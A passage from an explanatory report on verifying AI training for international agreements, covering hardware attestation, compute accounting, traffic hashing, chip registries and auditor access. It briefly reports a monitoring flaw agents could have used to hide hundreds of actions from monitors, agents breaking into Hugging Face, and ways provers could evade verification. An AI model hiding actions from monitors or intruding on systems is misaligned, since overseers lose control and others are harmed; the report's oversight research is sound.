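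Hashing the weights takes longer. Chantasantitam and colleagues took about 27 seconds to hash a 15-gigabyte model with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, hashing the 318 gigabytes of weights and optimizer state in the illustrative run would take almost ten minutes, but the run finishes an update every three minutes. The trainer already spreads this data over many machines, so each machine could hash its own share.

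### Demonstrations on real training

PAL\*M ran on an Intel processor and a single H100, an NVIDIA data-center accelerator. For a training job, it hashes the settings, the model's design, the dataset, the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and the finished weights. The signed evidence contains these hashes and the accelerator's report. A verifier can also link reports, for instance to check that the model that answered a question came from an attested fine-tune.

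Large datasets made this harder, because they don't fit in protected memory. If the program hashed the dataset once at the start and then read records from an ordinary disk, someone could change a record between the hashing and the reading. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when the trainer reads it. Trainers usually read records in random order, so the system combines the hashes by multiplication:

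MSH = h(d_1 ‖ 1) × h(d_2 ‖ 2) × … × h(d_n ‖ n) mod q,

where d_i is record *i* and *q* is a large prime. The product is the same in any order, just as 3 × 5 × 7 equals 7 × 3 × 5. Including the record's number exposes a disk that returns record 8 when the trainer asked for record 3.

Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record. Training GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, took 425 minutes with hashing and 401 without. When the dataset fit in protected memory and one hash was enough, hashing added about three seconds. For fine-tuning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the overhead was at most 2.3 percent. These figures exclude the overhead of protected execution, because the runs without hashing used the same protected machine.

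Attesting a single answer was much less efficient. An 8-billion-parameter model took 14.5 seconds to answer without attestation and 43 seconds with it, mostly because the system had to hash the whole model. Over a session of 50 questions, the overhead fell to 11 percent. In reinforcement learning, the same weights can generate many episodes, so the software would need to hash them only once per update.

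Chantasantitam and colleagues used a formal verification tool to check that the protocol protects against an attacker who controls the host machine's software. They leave training across several machines to future research.

AICert, the earlier system that Aguirre and Millet present, relies instead on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip on most server motherboards that stores measurements taken at startup. AICert adds hashes of the training procedure, the data and the finished weights. Because the chip is on the motherboard, AICert works on servers whose accelerators have no security features.

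*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) also deals with older accelerators, in this case for differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. A protected processor holds the weights, the optimizer state and the random numbers. An ordinary accelerator does the heavy computation, and the processor checks a random sample of the results by recomputing them. This could suit a developer with both old and new chips, though the verifier again depends on sampling.

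### Protected execution on accelerators

An accelerator in confidential mode blocks outside access to part of its memory. According to an article in ACM Queue, firewalls in NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, stop the processor and neighboring accelerators from reading the protected memory. Data enters through "bounce buffers", areas of shared memory that anyone on the machine can read but that hold only encrypted data. The accelerator copies the data from these buffers and decrypts it.

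Support for several accelerators is recent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rated attestation of training as still needing research and development, and gave the lack of such support as its central limitation. NVIDIA already had a mode for eight Hopper accelerators, and its newer documentation describes larger protected groups:

| NVIDIA generation | Largest protected group in the documentation |
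|---|---|
| Hopper | Eight accelerators and the four switches that connect them |
| Blackwell | Eight accelerators, with encrypted links between them |
| Rubin | A rack of 72 accelerators and 36 processors |

Earlier NVIDIA release notes listed only single-accelerator protection for Blackwell. For Rubin, NVIDIA describes the whole rack as one security domain. The illustrative run's 4,000 accelerators would still fill 56 such racks, or 500 eight-accelerator servers, and the verifier would need evidence linking them all.

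#### Measured costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on one eight-accelerator server with protection on and off. Their employer, Confidential.ai, has a commercial interest in the technology, but the paper reports poor results as well as good ones. The training results were:

| Model and number format | Step without protection | Step with protection | Increase |
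|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, of which each token uses a part | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

The extra time comes from encrypting traffic between accelerators. The arithmetic itself runs at almost full speed.

Protection slows text generation less if the software is set up well. In the main test, it reduced the output of eight accelerators by about 3 percent, but standard software without the right changes lost 30 to 40 percent in some configurations. The loss was smaller for longer answers, falling from about 14 percent at 256 tokens per request to about 1 percent at 2,048 tokens. This helps reinforcement learning, where episodes are often long.

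NVIDIA reports up to 98 percent of an unprotected system's performance in the headline for its own tests. Its results table shows losses of 1 to 7.5 percent.

If generation in the illustrative run took 3 percent longer and the updates 13 percent longer, protection would add about 93,000 chip-hours, or 5 percent of the total. The figure could be higher, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between an accelerator and the network card, so the data has to pass through the processors at both ends. A newer standard, TDISP, allows protected direct transfers if both the accelerator and the network card support it.

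Reinforcement learning also loads weights repeatedly, because a machine that generates episodes needs new ones after every update. In the tests, encrypted data reached an accelerator at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second, compared with about 52 without protection. Asad and Grunseid consider the slowdown important only when a model first loads, since the weights then stay on the accelerator. Sending 62 gigabytes of new weights to one accelerator after an update would take 6 to 18 seconds instead of about one, although several accelerators could each load a part.

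Confidential mode also disables detailed profiling of the accelerator, because the measurements could leak protected data. Engineers trying to find out why a large run is slow may object to this more than to the speed lost in confidential mode.

### Environments and graders on other machines

The demonstrations cover jobs in which one program reads a dataset and produces weights. In reinforcement learning, the trainer depends on thousands of environments, which mostly run on ordinary processors elsewhere in the data center. An unattested machine running an environment could send the trainer a false tool result, and the trainer would log the result as received, with every signature valid.

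The training environments could run in protected containers. NVIDIA's documentation describes containers that each run in their own hardware-protected environment under Kubernetes, a common system for managing large numbers of containers. If every episode started in a newly attested container and each attestation took one second, attestation would take about 2,800 machine-hours in the illustrative run. That is small compared with the run's 1.92 million chip-hours, but every machine would need a processor with the right security features.

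Attestation covers only a container's starting state. In a software engineering task, the model runs commands, installs packages and edits files, so the container soon differs from what the machine measured. The grader should therefore run outside the container, where the model can't change it. The grader can copy the finished files into a new container and run the tests there.

Before the trainer accepts scores from a grader on another machine, it should check that machine's attestation and add the grader's signature to the log entry. Outside grading services would have to offer attestation too. If a service doesn't, the verifier has to regrade a sample or leave those scores unchecked.

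Repairing environments during the run causes another difficulty. Suppose the measured software image contains all 2,000 environments and 138 need fixing. Each repair changes the image's measurement, so the developer has to restart the job or explain the mismatch. It would be easier to measure a small loading program that stays the same throughout. The loader hashes each environment, checks that the hash appears in the current manifest, and records the manifest version in the log. An inspector would have to read the loader very carefully, but only once.

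The key server could also require the developer to deposit each new manifest with a third party before the loader accepts it. Otherwise the developer could approve a harmful grader for an hour and then remove it.

Large developers use accelerators from several makers. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack post by elsiejang1, reports that Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and that Google's chips did not support confidential computing when the post appeared. VentureBeat mentions AMD's Helios as an alternative to NVIDIA's protected racks. A run that uses several kinds of chip needs a set of reference values for each, and any chip without attestation leaves a gap in the evidence.

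### Limits of a valid report

Attestation shows which software the machine loaded but not whether that software is sound, so a job with a harmful grader listed in its manifest still produces a valid report. The verifier also has to know that the measured program has no setting that loads unmeasured code later.

The attestation report also covers only the machines that take part. A developer could run an attested job on 4,000 accelerators and an undeclared one on the cluster's other 6,000.

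*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that TEE guarantees weaken when the prover owns the hardware and can physically access it, because TEEs are designed mainly to resist software attacks. The survey concludes that a verifier has to assess where a TEE runs separately from its attestation. Cloud customers can rely on the cloud company to guard the machines, but no independent party guards a developer's own data center, so the verifier needs tamper-resistant hardware or some control over the building.

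### Hardware that both sides could trust

A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector whether someone has opened it. This may be enough if inspectors visit regularly and a broken seal has consequences. An enclosure can also react to tampering by erasing the chip's signing key, so the chip can no longer produce valid reports.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes enclosures of this kind, under the name FlexHEG. Each enclosure contains one or more AI chips and a second chip, the guarantee processor. If sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secrets. The owners can also set it to disable its AI chips permanently, for example by blowing tiny fuses. Authenticated links between the devices would allow joint claims about a job that runs on thousands of chips.

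Scher and Thiergart suggest that, besides signing reports, the guarantee processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. It could also enforce rules, for instance by refusing to run a training program that isn't on an approved list. Enforcement gives a lot of power to whoever controls the rules, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

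*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building these guarantees into new accelerators and adding them to existing ones. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could probably design and test one version of such guarantees in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed tamper-proof server enclosures as an open engineering problem.

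An enclosure doesn't help if the verifier distrusts the chip inside it. Under a treaty, one side's companies might design the chips and the other side's might manufacture them. A hidden feature in a chip could send the verifier false reports or leak the prover's secrets. Baker and colleagues call for published security designs, and for ways to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the design. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others that found no single checking technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

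Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by designing their traffic-hashing device so that the two sides don't have to trust a shared processor. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass fiber with no electronics, sends part of the light from a cable to each side. The prover can see every hash that goes to the verifier and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers the device needs with a coin-flip protocol. In a simple version, each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither side can control the result.

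Unlike attestation, this design records what entered and left the data center but not which program ran inside, so the verifier still has to replay some of the work. It also requires both sides to monitor the building in case someone adds another cable.

| Approach | What the verifier still has to trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing on commercial chips | The chip makers and whoever guards the machines | On sale; the published training tests cover one server |
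| A protected processor that checks ordinary accelerators | The processor's maker and a large enough sample | Academic research |
| FlexHEG | The guarantee processor and the enclosure | Design studies |
| Traffic hashing with optical splitters | The physical monitoring of the building | A design; a demonstration might take a small team a few months |

Baker and colleagues also suggest using small computing clusters that both sides can guard, which would be much easier to secure than a cluster of 10,000 accelerators. Checking which model wrote 3,200 episodes of the illustrative run takes 100 to 160 chip-hours, so an eight-accelerator server could do it in less than a day. Re-executing 100 updates would occupy 64 accelerators for a little over two days. The small cluster can only test records the developer brings, so the verifier also needs evidence from the large cluster that those records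 are complete.

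## Reconciling declared training with compute records

Compute accounting can provide part of that evidence. The verifier adds up the hours that a cluster's accelerators could have worked, subtracts the hours when they were idle and the hours that declared jobs explain, and looks at the remainder:

unexplained = available − idle − declared.

If the remainder is too small for a violation, the cluster can't have hosted one, whatever the developer left out of its logs.

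The illustrative cluster has 10,000 accelerators, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. Its accounts for the month might look like this:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available | 7,200,000 |
| Idle, under repair or restarting | 720,000 |
| The declared reinforcement-learning run | 1,920,000 |
| Other declared training and tests | 1,060,000 |
| Serving customers | 3,500,000 |
| Unexplained | 0 |

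The accounts balance, but every entry is a measurement and has some error. If the errors total 2 percent of the available hours, 144,000 chip-hours could be missing. That is the output of 200 accelerators over a month, enough for a run 7.5 percent as large as the declared one.

Whether this error is acceptable depends on the rule. Under a treaty that bans runs of a million chip-hours, it could be acceptable for one month. But if the error went the same way every month, it would add up to about 1.75 million chip-hours over a year, almost another full run. The verifier therefore has to carry unexplained hours forward from month to month.

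An error of 144,000 chip-hours is far too large for an inspector worried about a hidden reward. At *RLVE*'s upper figure of 1,500 chip-hours per run, it would be enough for 96 short reinforcement-learning runs.

Baker and colleagues expect measurements of this kind to work best early in an agreement, because each year a given AI capability takes less compute and the world has more chips.

### Three ways to measure the work

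Counting active hours is fairly easy. A meter on each server's power supply shows when the server is busy, and cameras and tamper-evident housings protect the meter. It is harder to check that a declared job needed the hours the developer assigned to it, because an AI chip's utilization can be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 90 percent of its theoretical peak, depending on the job, the hardware and the software.

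Engineers measure this efficiency in two ways. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of the hardware's peak throughput used for arithmetic the model needs. Training software often recomputes intermediate results instead of fetching stored copies, and hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) also counts this repeated arithmetic.

Baker and colleagues describe three options. In the first, the verifier assumes that the developer ran its declared jobs efficiently:

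chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × MFU).

Suppose a chip can do at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour and a declared job needs 1.8 × 10^24. At an MFU of 50 percent, which is already common in training, the job takes 1 million chip-hours. An honest developer that reached only 40 percent would have used 1.25 million chip-hours and could not account for 250,000 of them to a verifier that assumed 50 percent. If the verifier assumed 40 percent to avoid this false alarm, a developer that reached 50 percent would have 250,000 chip-hours left for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best efficiency that developers achieve in practice and giving less efficient developers technical help to reach it.

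The next option estimates the operations from the chips' power draw:

operations = ∫ P(t) · e(t) dt,

where P is the power in watts and e is the number of operations the chip does per joule. A chip that draws 500 watts and does a trillion operations per joule does 500 trillion operations a second. But e changes with the number format, the amount of memory traffic, the clock speed and the temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, which is about as much as the entire error in the example.

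The verifier compares this estimate with the declared operations plus an agreed allowance for repeated ones. Prohibiting repetition would make training much less efficient. The method suits text generation better than training because text generation doesn't normally repeat operations.

The last option is to work out how a declared job's power draw and network traffic should vary over time, either by running the job on similar chips or by modeling it. The verifier then counts only the hours that show the expected pattern. This can also support the efficiency assumption, because a change that made a job much faster would probably alter its pattern. It is still unclear how well a job could be made to imitate another's pattern.

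| Option | Sensors | Assumption about efficiency | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Meters that show when chips are active | Declared jobs came close to the best practical MFU | Honest but inefficient developers fail |
| Estimate operations from power | Power and temperature sensors, ideally on each chip | Chips repeated no more work than agreed | Operations per joule vary with the job and conditions |
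| Match physical patterns | Sensors that record power and traffic in detail | None, because the verifier compares patterns | One job might resemble another |

Finer measurements reduce the error but require more equipment. Putting a sensor on every accelerator would take millions of sensors, since NVIDIA alone shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. One meter per rack is much simpler, but it also measures the processors and network equipment. Inspectors would also have to look for unmetered cables and backup generators. They could read the sensor logs on site with the owner present, as international nuclear inspectors do.

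All three options assume that the declared jobs took place. The replay and re-execution checks have to establish this, because accounts full of invented jobs would also balance.

### Records to compare

Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting as a registry of everything the chips did. The data center keeps the registry, the verifier tests whether it is correct, and the data center then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Several ordinary business records can help with the testing:

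| Record | What it shows | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log, kept by the software that assigns jobs to chips | Which job had which chips, and when | Active hours from the meters |
| Power readings | When each server or rack was busy | The declared start and end of each job |
| Network traffic | How much data moved between machines | The traffic that the declared jobs should produce |
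| Billing records | Chip-hours charged to customers and internal teams | The scheduler log and the company's accounts |
| Repair records | Which chips were out of service | Typical failure rates |
| Reward log and checkpoints | When each update happened | The chips assigned to the run |

The illustrative run took 20 days. If the scheduler log showed that it held its 4,000 accelerators for 23 days, the developer would have to explain the extra 288,000 chip-hours. A crash and a slow restart might account for some of them. But if the power readings showed the chips under heavy load during the supposed restart, the verifier would have good reason to investigate.

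Claims about idle chips also need checking. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's figures for Llama 3 to estimate roughly one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the illustrative cluster should have about 144 failures a month. If the developer reported 1,500, the verifier could ask to see the broken parts.

The developer writes most of these records itself, so records that others keep, such as the electricity company's bills and customers' invoices, are more valuable. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement because a company can forge documents, though forgery is riskier when employees have a safe way to report it. They also recommend asking whether a declared use makes sense. For example, an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulation would look suspicious. Jobs unrelated to AI need their own checks unless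 the developer moves them to chips that the agreement doesn't cover.

### Why reinforcement learning is hard to pick out

In workload classification, the verifier uses outside measurements, such as power draw, to judge whether a chip is training a model or serving one to users. Baker and colleagues consider this useful but too coarse to check rules about particular kinds of training. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult when a state wants to mislead the classifier. They think temporary access to the code would help, because the verifier could then collect correctly labeled examples.

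Reinforcement learning is especially hard to reconcile with compute records because generating episodes is the same kind of work as serving users. Generating text took an estimated 82 percent of the illustrative run's chip-hours. A perfect classifier would label those hours as serving and the rest as training, and the verifier could not determine from either label what the developer had rewarded.

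A verifier can also check how often the weights change. A commercial service may use the same weights for weeks, while machines that generate episodes need new weights after each update, about every three minutes in the illustrative run. Customers can also confirm that they received and paid for a service's text. But developers generate a lot of text for their own use, such as testing models or making training data. For that text, the verifier has to ask which model wrote it and where it went.

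### Limits on communication between racks

Scher and Thiergart favor limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection can carry users' questions and the model's answers but not the gradients that machines exchange when they train a large model together.

The online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates how a bandwidth limit would affect text services and training. Cables between racks carry around 400 gigabytes per second, but a rack of 100 chips serving users receives only about 20 kilobytes per second, an estimate based on Google's reported volume of text. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second would therefore hardly affect a text service. At that speed, sending a 10-gigabyte gradient would take 28 hours instead of a fraction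 of a second, and ten thousand updates would take more than 30 years.

The limit constrains reinforcement learning much less, because episodes are text. The episodes for one update of the illustrative run total roughly 40 megabytes. Divided among 33 racks over three minutes, that is about 7 kilobytes per second per rack, well below the limit. Sending new weights back to those racks, however, would take about a week for a 62-gigabyte checkpoint. Even so, according to the essay, developers could probably adapt to the limits in existing prototypes.

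The author would be confident that verification slowed training substantially only if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The verifier can account for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory.
- The data center wipes its machines' memory every few minutes.
- Replay is so exact that less than 0.01 percent of the output could carry undeclared results. In the prototypes at the time, the figure was about 1 percent.

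To check memory, the verifier has the chips store random-looking data that takes time to generate, then asks for random pieces of it. A chip can answer quickly only if it has kept the data. In a rack with 19.2 terabytes of accelerator memory, a one-gigabyte model would take up 0.005 percent, so the verifier would have to account for nearly all the memory to rule out a model that small.

When the essay was written, no prototype was known to meet any of the conditions. In a later note, the author was more hopeful and expected some prototypes within months, with memory checks and replay the most likely to work. The essay also warns that all of these limits assume current training algorithms, and might fail if developers had AI systems that could quickly invent new algorithms.

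### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

Even perfect records of chip-hours would show little about what a job did. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya, argues that totals such as the amount of compute used for training can't show whether a developer followed more specific rules. One example is a rule that models must keep their reasoning readable. The draft therefore recommends capturing evidence of every job.

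Cankaya and colleagues designed their traffic-hashing devices to capture this evidence. The devices sit between the data center's internal network and the outside world, at a point where the data center has already decrypted incoming traffic. They hash the traffic, overwrite the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, and release the packets on a fixed schedule.

When the verifier challenges a hash, the prover has to reproduce the traffic it covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet holds one token, and the model gives two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To reproduce this traffic, the prover sends both questions and their answers to the secure facility, where the declared model has to generate the same 150 packets.

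If the verifier repeats this often enough and the hashes match, it can conclude that declared jobs produced nearly all the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues argue that the cluster would then have had no time or spare capacity for hidden work. This argument again relies on compute accounting, because the verifier has to know how much work the chips could have done.

The estimated storage cost is low. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, would send out 200 million tokens every second. At 200 bytes per token, which is a wasteful but common format, that is about 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of a data center that size. The estimate is deliberately high, and sending several tokens at a time or compressing the data would reduce it a lot.

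The design depends on several assumptions:

- The cluster mainly serves language models to outside customers.
- Guards, cameras and inspections ensure that no data leaves by another route.
- The prover keeps everything that the devices hash for as long as the agreement requires.
- A separate facility can repeat the computations.

It does not cover the replay, the physical monitoring, traffic between machines inside the cluster, or undeclared clusters. It also does not determine whether a declared job was allowed. Nobody has built the full device yet, and its designers want security specialists to attack it before anyone relies on it.

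Some information could still leak unnoticed, mainly in the model's own output, because replay has to tolerate small numerical differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the worst case at about 40 megabits per second for a cluster of 200,000 accelerators. Software that gives exactly the same results each time would prevent most of this leakage. They point to DeepSeek, which released such software for a large production model in 2026 and reported little loss of speed.

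An entire reinforcement-learning run can take place inside the monitored building. The model, environments, graders and trainer exchange data over the internal network, so none of it passes the monitoring devices. The verifier may get no evidence until someone uses the finished model. If the cluster serves customers with weights that an undeclared fine-tune has changed, replaying their requests on the declared weights won't reproduce the answers exactly. Replay may still miss a light fine-tune, and a model used only inside the building might never produce any traffic to check.

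A failed replay can have an innocent cause, so Cankaya's draft recommends that the two sides agree beforehand on how to investigate failures, in stages that each involve more disclosure. Otherwise a cheater could blame every failure on faulty equipment, or a verifier could treat every fault as a treaty violation. The draft also aims to keep the cost of the whole system below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent.

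### The dispute over Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made these methods part of a detailed political proposal. The group published the scenario, known as Plan A, in the week after July 4, 2026, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It offers the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040.

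*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes the plan's case that verification is feasible. About 99 percent of the computing that matters for AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. A secret project relying on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

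The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) had reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it found that countries could probably verify rules for AI data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require them to build verification hardware and install it in the data centers.

Critics of Plan A have focused on how a verifier would make sure that a data center only served models and didn't train them. The plan's methods include slow connections between racks, memory wipes, and replay of sampled traffic. In an early test, the engineering firm Amodo Design took about 24 hours to wipe one rack and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. A contributor to the plan replied that keeping storage drives outside the racks would avoid the leftover data and might cut the time to 43 minutes.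 That would still be much too long to allow a wipe every few minutes.

Another objection was that replay shows which program ran but not whether the program was training a model. The contributor answered that the plan would allow only approved weights and serving software, so the verifier would only have to check for a match. This answer works for a data center where all training is forbidden, but if some reinforcement learning is allowed, the verifier would also need to approve the training program, environments and graders, and check that the developer used them.

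The proofs of compartmentalization mentioned earlier are another answer, and they don't require the verifier to read the program. The prover shows that each output follows from a fixed model, a small input and a limited amount of computation. A million tokens of input take up about 2 megabytes, but repeating one training step of a very large model would require its weights and optimizer state, which take up 10 to 20 terabytes.

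The critics and the contributor also disagreed about zero-knowledge proofs, which the plan treats as requiring too much computing. A critic pointed out that even if a proof takes a million times as much computing as the original work, proving one token in a billion would use 0.1 percent of the cluster's capacity. The contributor thought this might be right but worried that each proof would have to cover all the text before the token. The critic replied that the prover could commit to its intermediate results and prove a single step.

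Checking one token in a billion may be enough when the goal is to slow down frontier training, but a verifier looking for a small number of altered episodes would need far more proofs. The episodes in the illustrative run contain about 100 billion tokens in total, so at that rate the verifier would check only about 100 tokens. If a billion tokens were false, enough to fill 100,000 episodes, the check would miss them more than a third of the time.

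Other objections are political. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to the claim that only a world dictatorship could enforce rules on chips. It compares Plan A's rules to long-standing regulation of ordinary foods. Under the plan, chip factories, large buyers and data centers would register with their government and accept inspections, and a buyer would need permission to resell chips.

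Whether Plan A is feasible also depends on how many chips remain outside the declared data centers. At the most optimistic end of the plan's range, only 0.1 percent of the world's AI computing would be unmonitored. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests it could be hard to tell whether a government had diverted 5 percent of its country's computing to secret sites.

### Clusters that nobody declared

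All of these checks require the verifier to know where the cluster is. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives reasons to look for chips rather than data or algorithms. Frontier training needs an enormous amount of computing, which has doubled about every six months for a decade. The equipment also fills large buildings, which makes it easier to monitor.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centers. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so there are few places to monitor. Developers are also getting better at training across many small sites, which a search for large buildings could miss.

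A chip registry works like the accounts for a single cluster, except that the entries are chips:

missing = made − destroyed − located at declared sites.

Small percentages matter here too. If 1 percent of the H100s that NVIDIA shipped in 2024 were missing, that would be 15,000 to 20,000 chips, more than the illustrative cluster has.

The verifier can check a random sample from the registry instead of visiting every chip. If 1 percent of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. A single missing chip might be an honest mistake, so the verifier would then check a larger sample. Chips that companies sold before the registry began are harder to include, because their owners would have to declare them and the verifier would have to reconstruct where they had been.

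Inspectors could start by counting the chips in each data center and installing cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places, since the response time limits how far away a chip can be. The chip's secret key would need strong protection, because anyone who extracted it could fake the answers.

Baker and colleagues list several ways to search directly for hidden sites, including satellite and infrared images, news reports, records from companies that supply data center equipment, and inspections of suspicious buildings. They treat all of these as supplements because a well-hidden site could go undetected.

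*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that intelligence agencies' past estimates of rivals' hidden assets, such as tanks and warheads, had a median error of 15 percent. The author expects computing to be easier to count than missiles, but nobody has tested this against a state that was hiding chips.

People involved in a secret training project may report it even if instruments miss it. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project of that size would also need builders, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between employees and the verifier, so that an employer can't tell who has reported something. They caution that a state could use a small, carefully chosen team, and that AI systems may reduce the number of people a project needs.

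A short fine-tune needs few people and little equipment. One server with eight accelerators could complete a run of 1,500 chip-hours in about eight days. Baker and colleagues suggest that the registry could exempt people who own only a few chips, so the server might not be registered. The verifier would have the best chance of discovering such a run by comparing the released weights with their declared training history.

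## How auditors get access to secret training records

Auditors need material that developers keep secret to read environments, replay episodes and re-execute updates. Zero-knowledge proofs would protect this material, but they are too slow for a large run, so for now someone other than the developer has to handle the records.

The main proposals differ in where that happens and who owns the machines:

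| Arrangement | Who controls the machines | What could leak | Who could falsify the result | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors on the developer's premises | The developer | Whatever the auditors remember | The developer, by choosing what they see | In use at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Air-gapped facility that reruns sampled records | Prover, verifier and a third party, each with its own cluster | Very little beyond the verdict, unless the isolation fails | Nobody acting alone, if each side's own cluster is sound | A design, mostly from existing parts |
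| Data center verified by both sides | Both sides jointly | Anything in the rerun jobs, through a hidden flaw in the chips | Whoever made the chips or tampered with them | Years of research away |
| AI system that reports a limited result | Whoever hosts it | A few bits per answer | Whoever trained the model or wrote the files it reads | Early demonstrations |

### On the developer's premises

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher inside OpenAI to test how well the company monitors its own AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They were escorted while they worked and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents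 could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The company says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

The visit shows that outsiders can find real problems this way, but everyone else has to take a lot on trust because the developer owns the computers and edits the findings. An auditor who reads a grader on a company laptop should at least hash the file on a machine the company doesn't control. Otherwise, the auditor can't be sure it is the file in the manifest.

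Time also limits what auditors can inspect. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated and spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). To read all 2,000 environments in the illustrative run in six days, each member of a three-person team would have to read about 111 a day.

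### A sealed room with three sets of machines

In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya proposes putting three small air-gapped clusters, which have no connection to any outside network, inside the prover's data center. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust one of them, and the clusters use hardware and software from different sources.

The verifier picks records and sends their hashes into the room over a one-way optical link. The prover supplies the records, and optical splitters copy them to all three clusters. Each cluster checks the records against the hashes, repeats the computation and produces its own verdict. Output leaves the room only if the verdicts agree, and both sides see all of it. If there is no problem, the output can be as short as the hashes the verifier sent.

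Cankaya designed the room for checking captured network traffic, but it would also work for checking a reward log. The prover would bring in an episode with its environment, grader and checkpoint, and the clusters would replay the episode and grade it again.

The verifier's cluster handles the prover's weights but has no way to send them out. The prover's cluster can't force a false pass, because the verifier's cluster would produce a different result. The verifier doesn't need to trust the accelerators in its own cluster. A small, simple computer gives them the inputs and withholds the logged result, so a compromised accelerator has no answer to copy.

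A verifier could still leak one bit by deliberately making its cluster disagree, so the two sides need to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. The room's equipment may fill only three racks, so guards can watch it much more closely than a whole data center.

Arms-control researchers have built a similar system, CIVET, which analyzes radiation readings from a nuclear warhead and gives inspectors only a go or no-go result. Rerunning a software engineering task is far more complicated than analyzing those readings, and Cankaya's draft still lists basic open problems, such as how to supply the room with power securely.

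### A data center that both sides trust

Scher and Thiergart describe a data center that every party considers secure enough to rerun declared work without leaking it. It would have more computing capacity than a small room. In the illustrative run, finding one of ten false updates takes 90,000 chip-hours of checking, which a shared cluster of 1,000 accelerators could do in nearly four days.

Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and list it among the projects that have to start early. Cankaya thinks researchers should give very low priority to general-purpose chips that two rival states can both trust. He writes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics of this kind and failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. If he is right, a shared data center would need the same duplicated machines as the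 sealed room, at a much greater cost.

### AI systems as confidential inspectors

Someone still has to judge whether an environment rewards a model for avoiding shutdown. An AI system could read all 2,000 environments inside a sealed room and report only a short answer. Cankaya's draft mentions a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and can answer only True, False, Unsure or Error.

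An answer chosen from four options reveals at most two bits, so 1,000 answers reveal at most 250 bytes. That is far less data than a model's weights contain, but well-chosen questions can still extract a valuable secret. Twenty yes-or-no answers can narrow a training setting to about a millionth of its possible range. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on the questions, or at least on their number.

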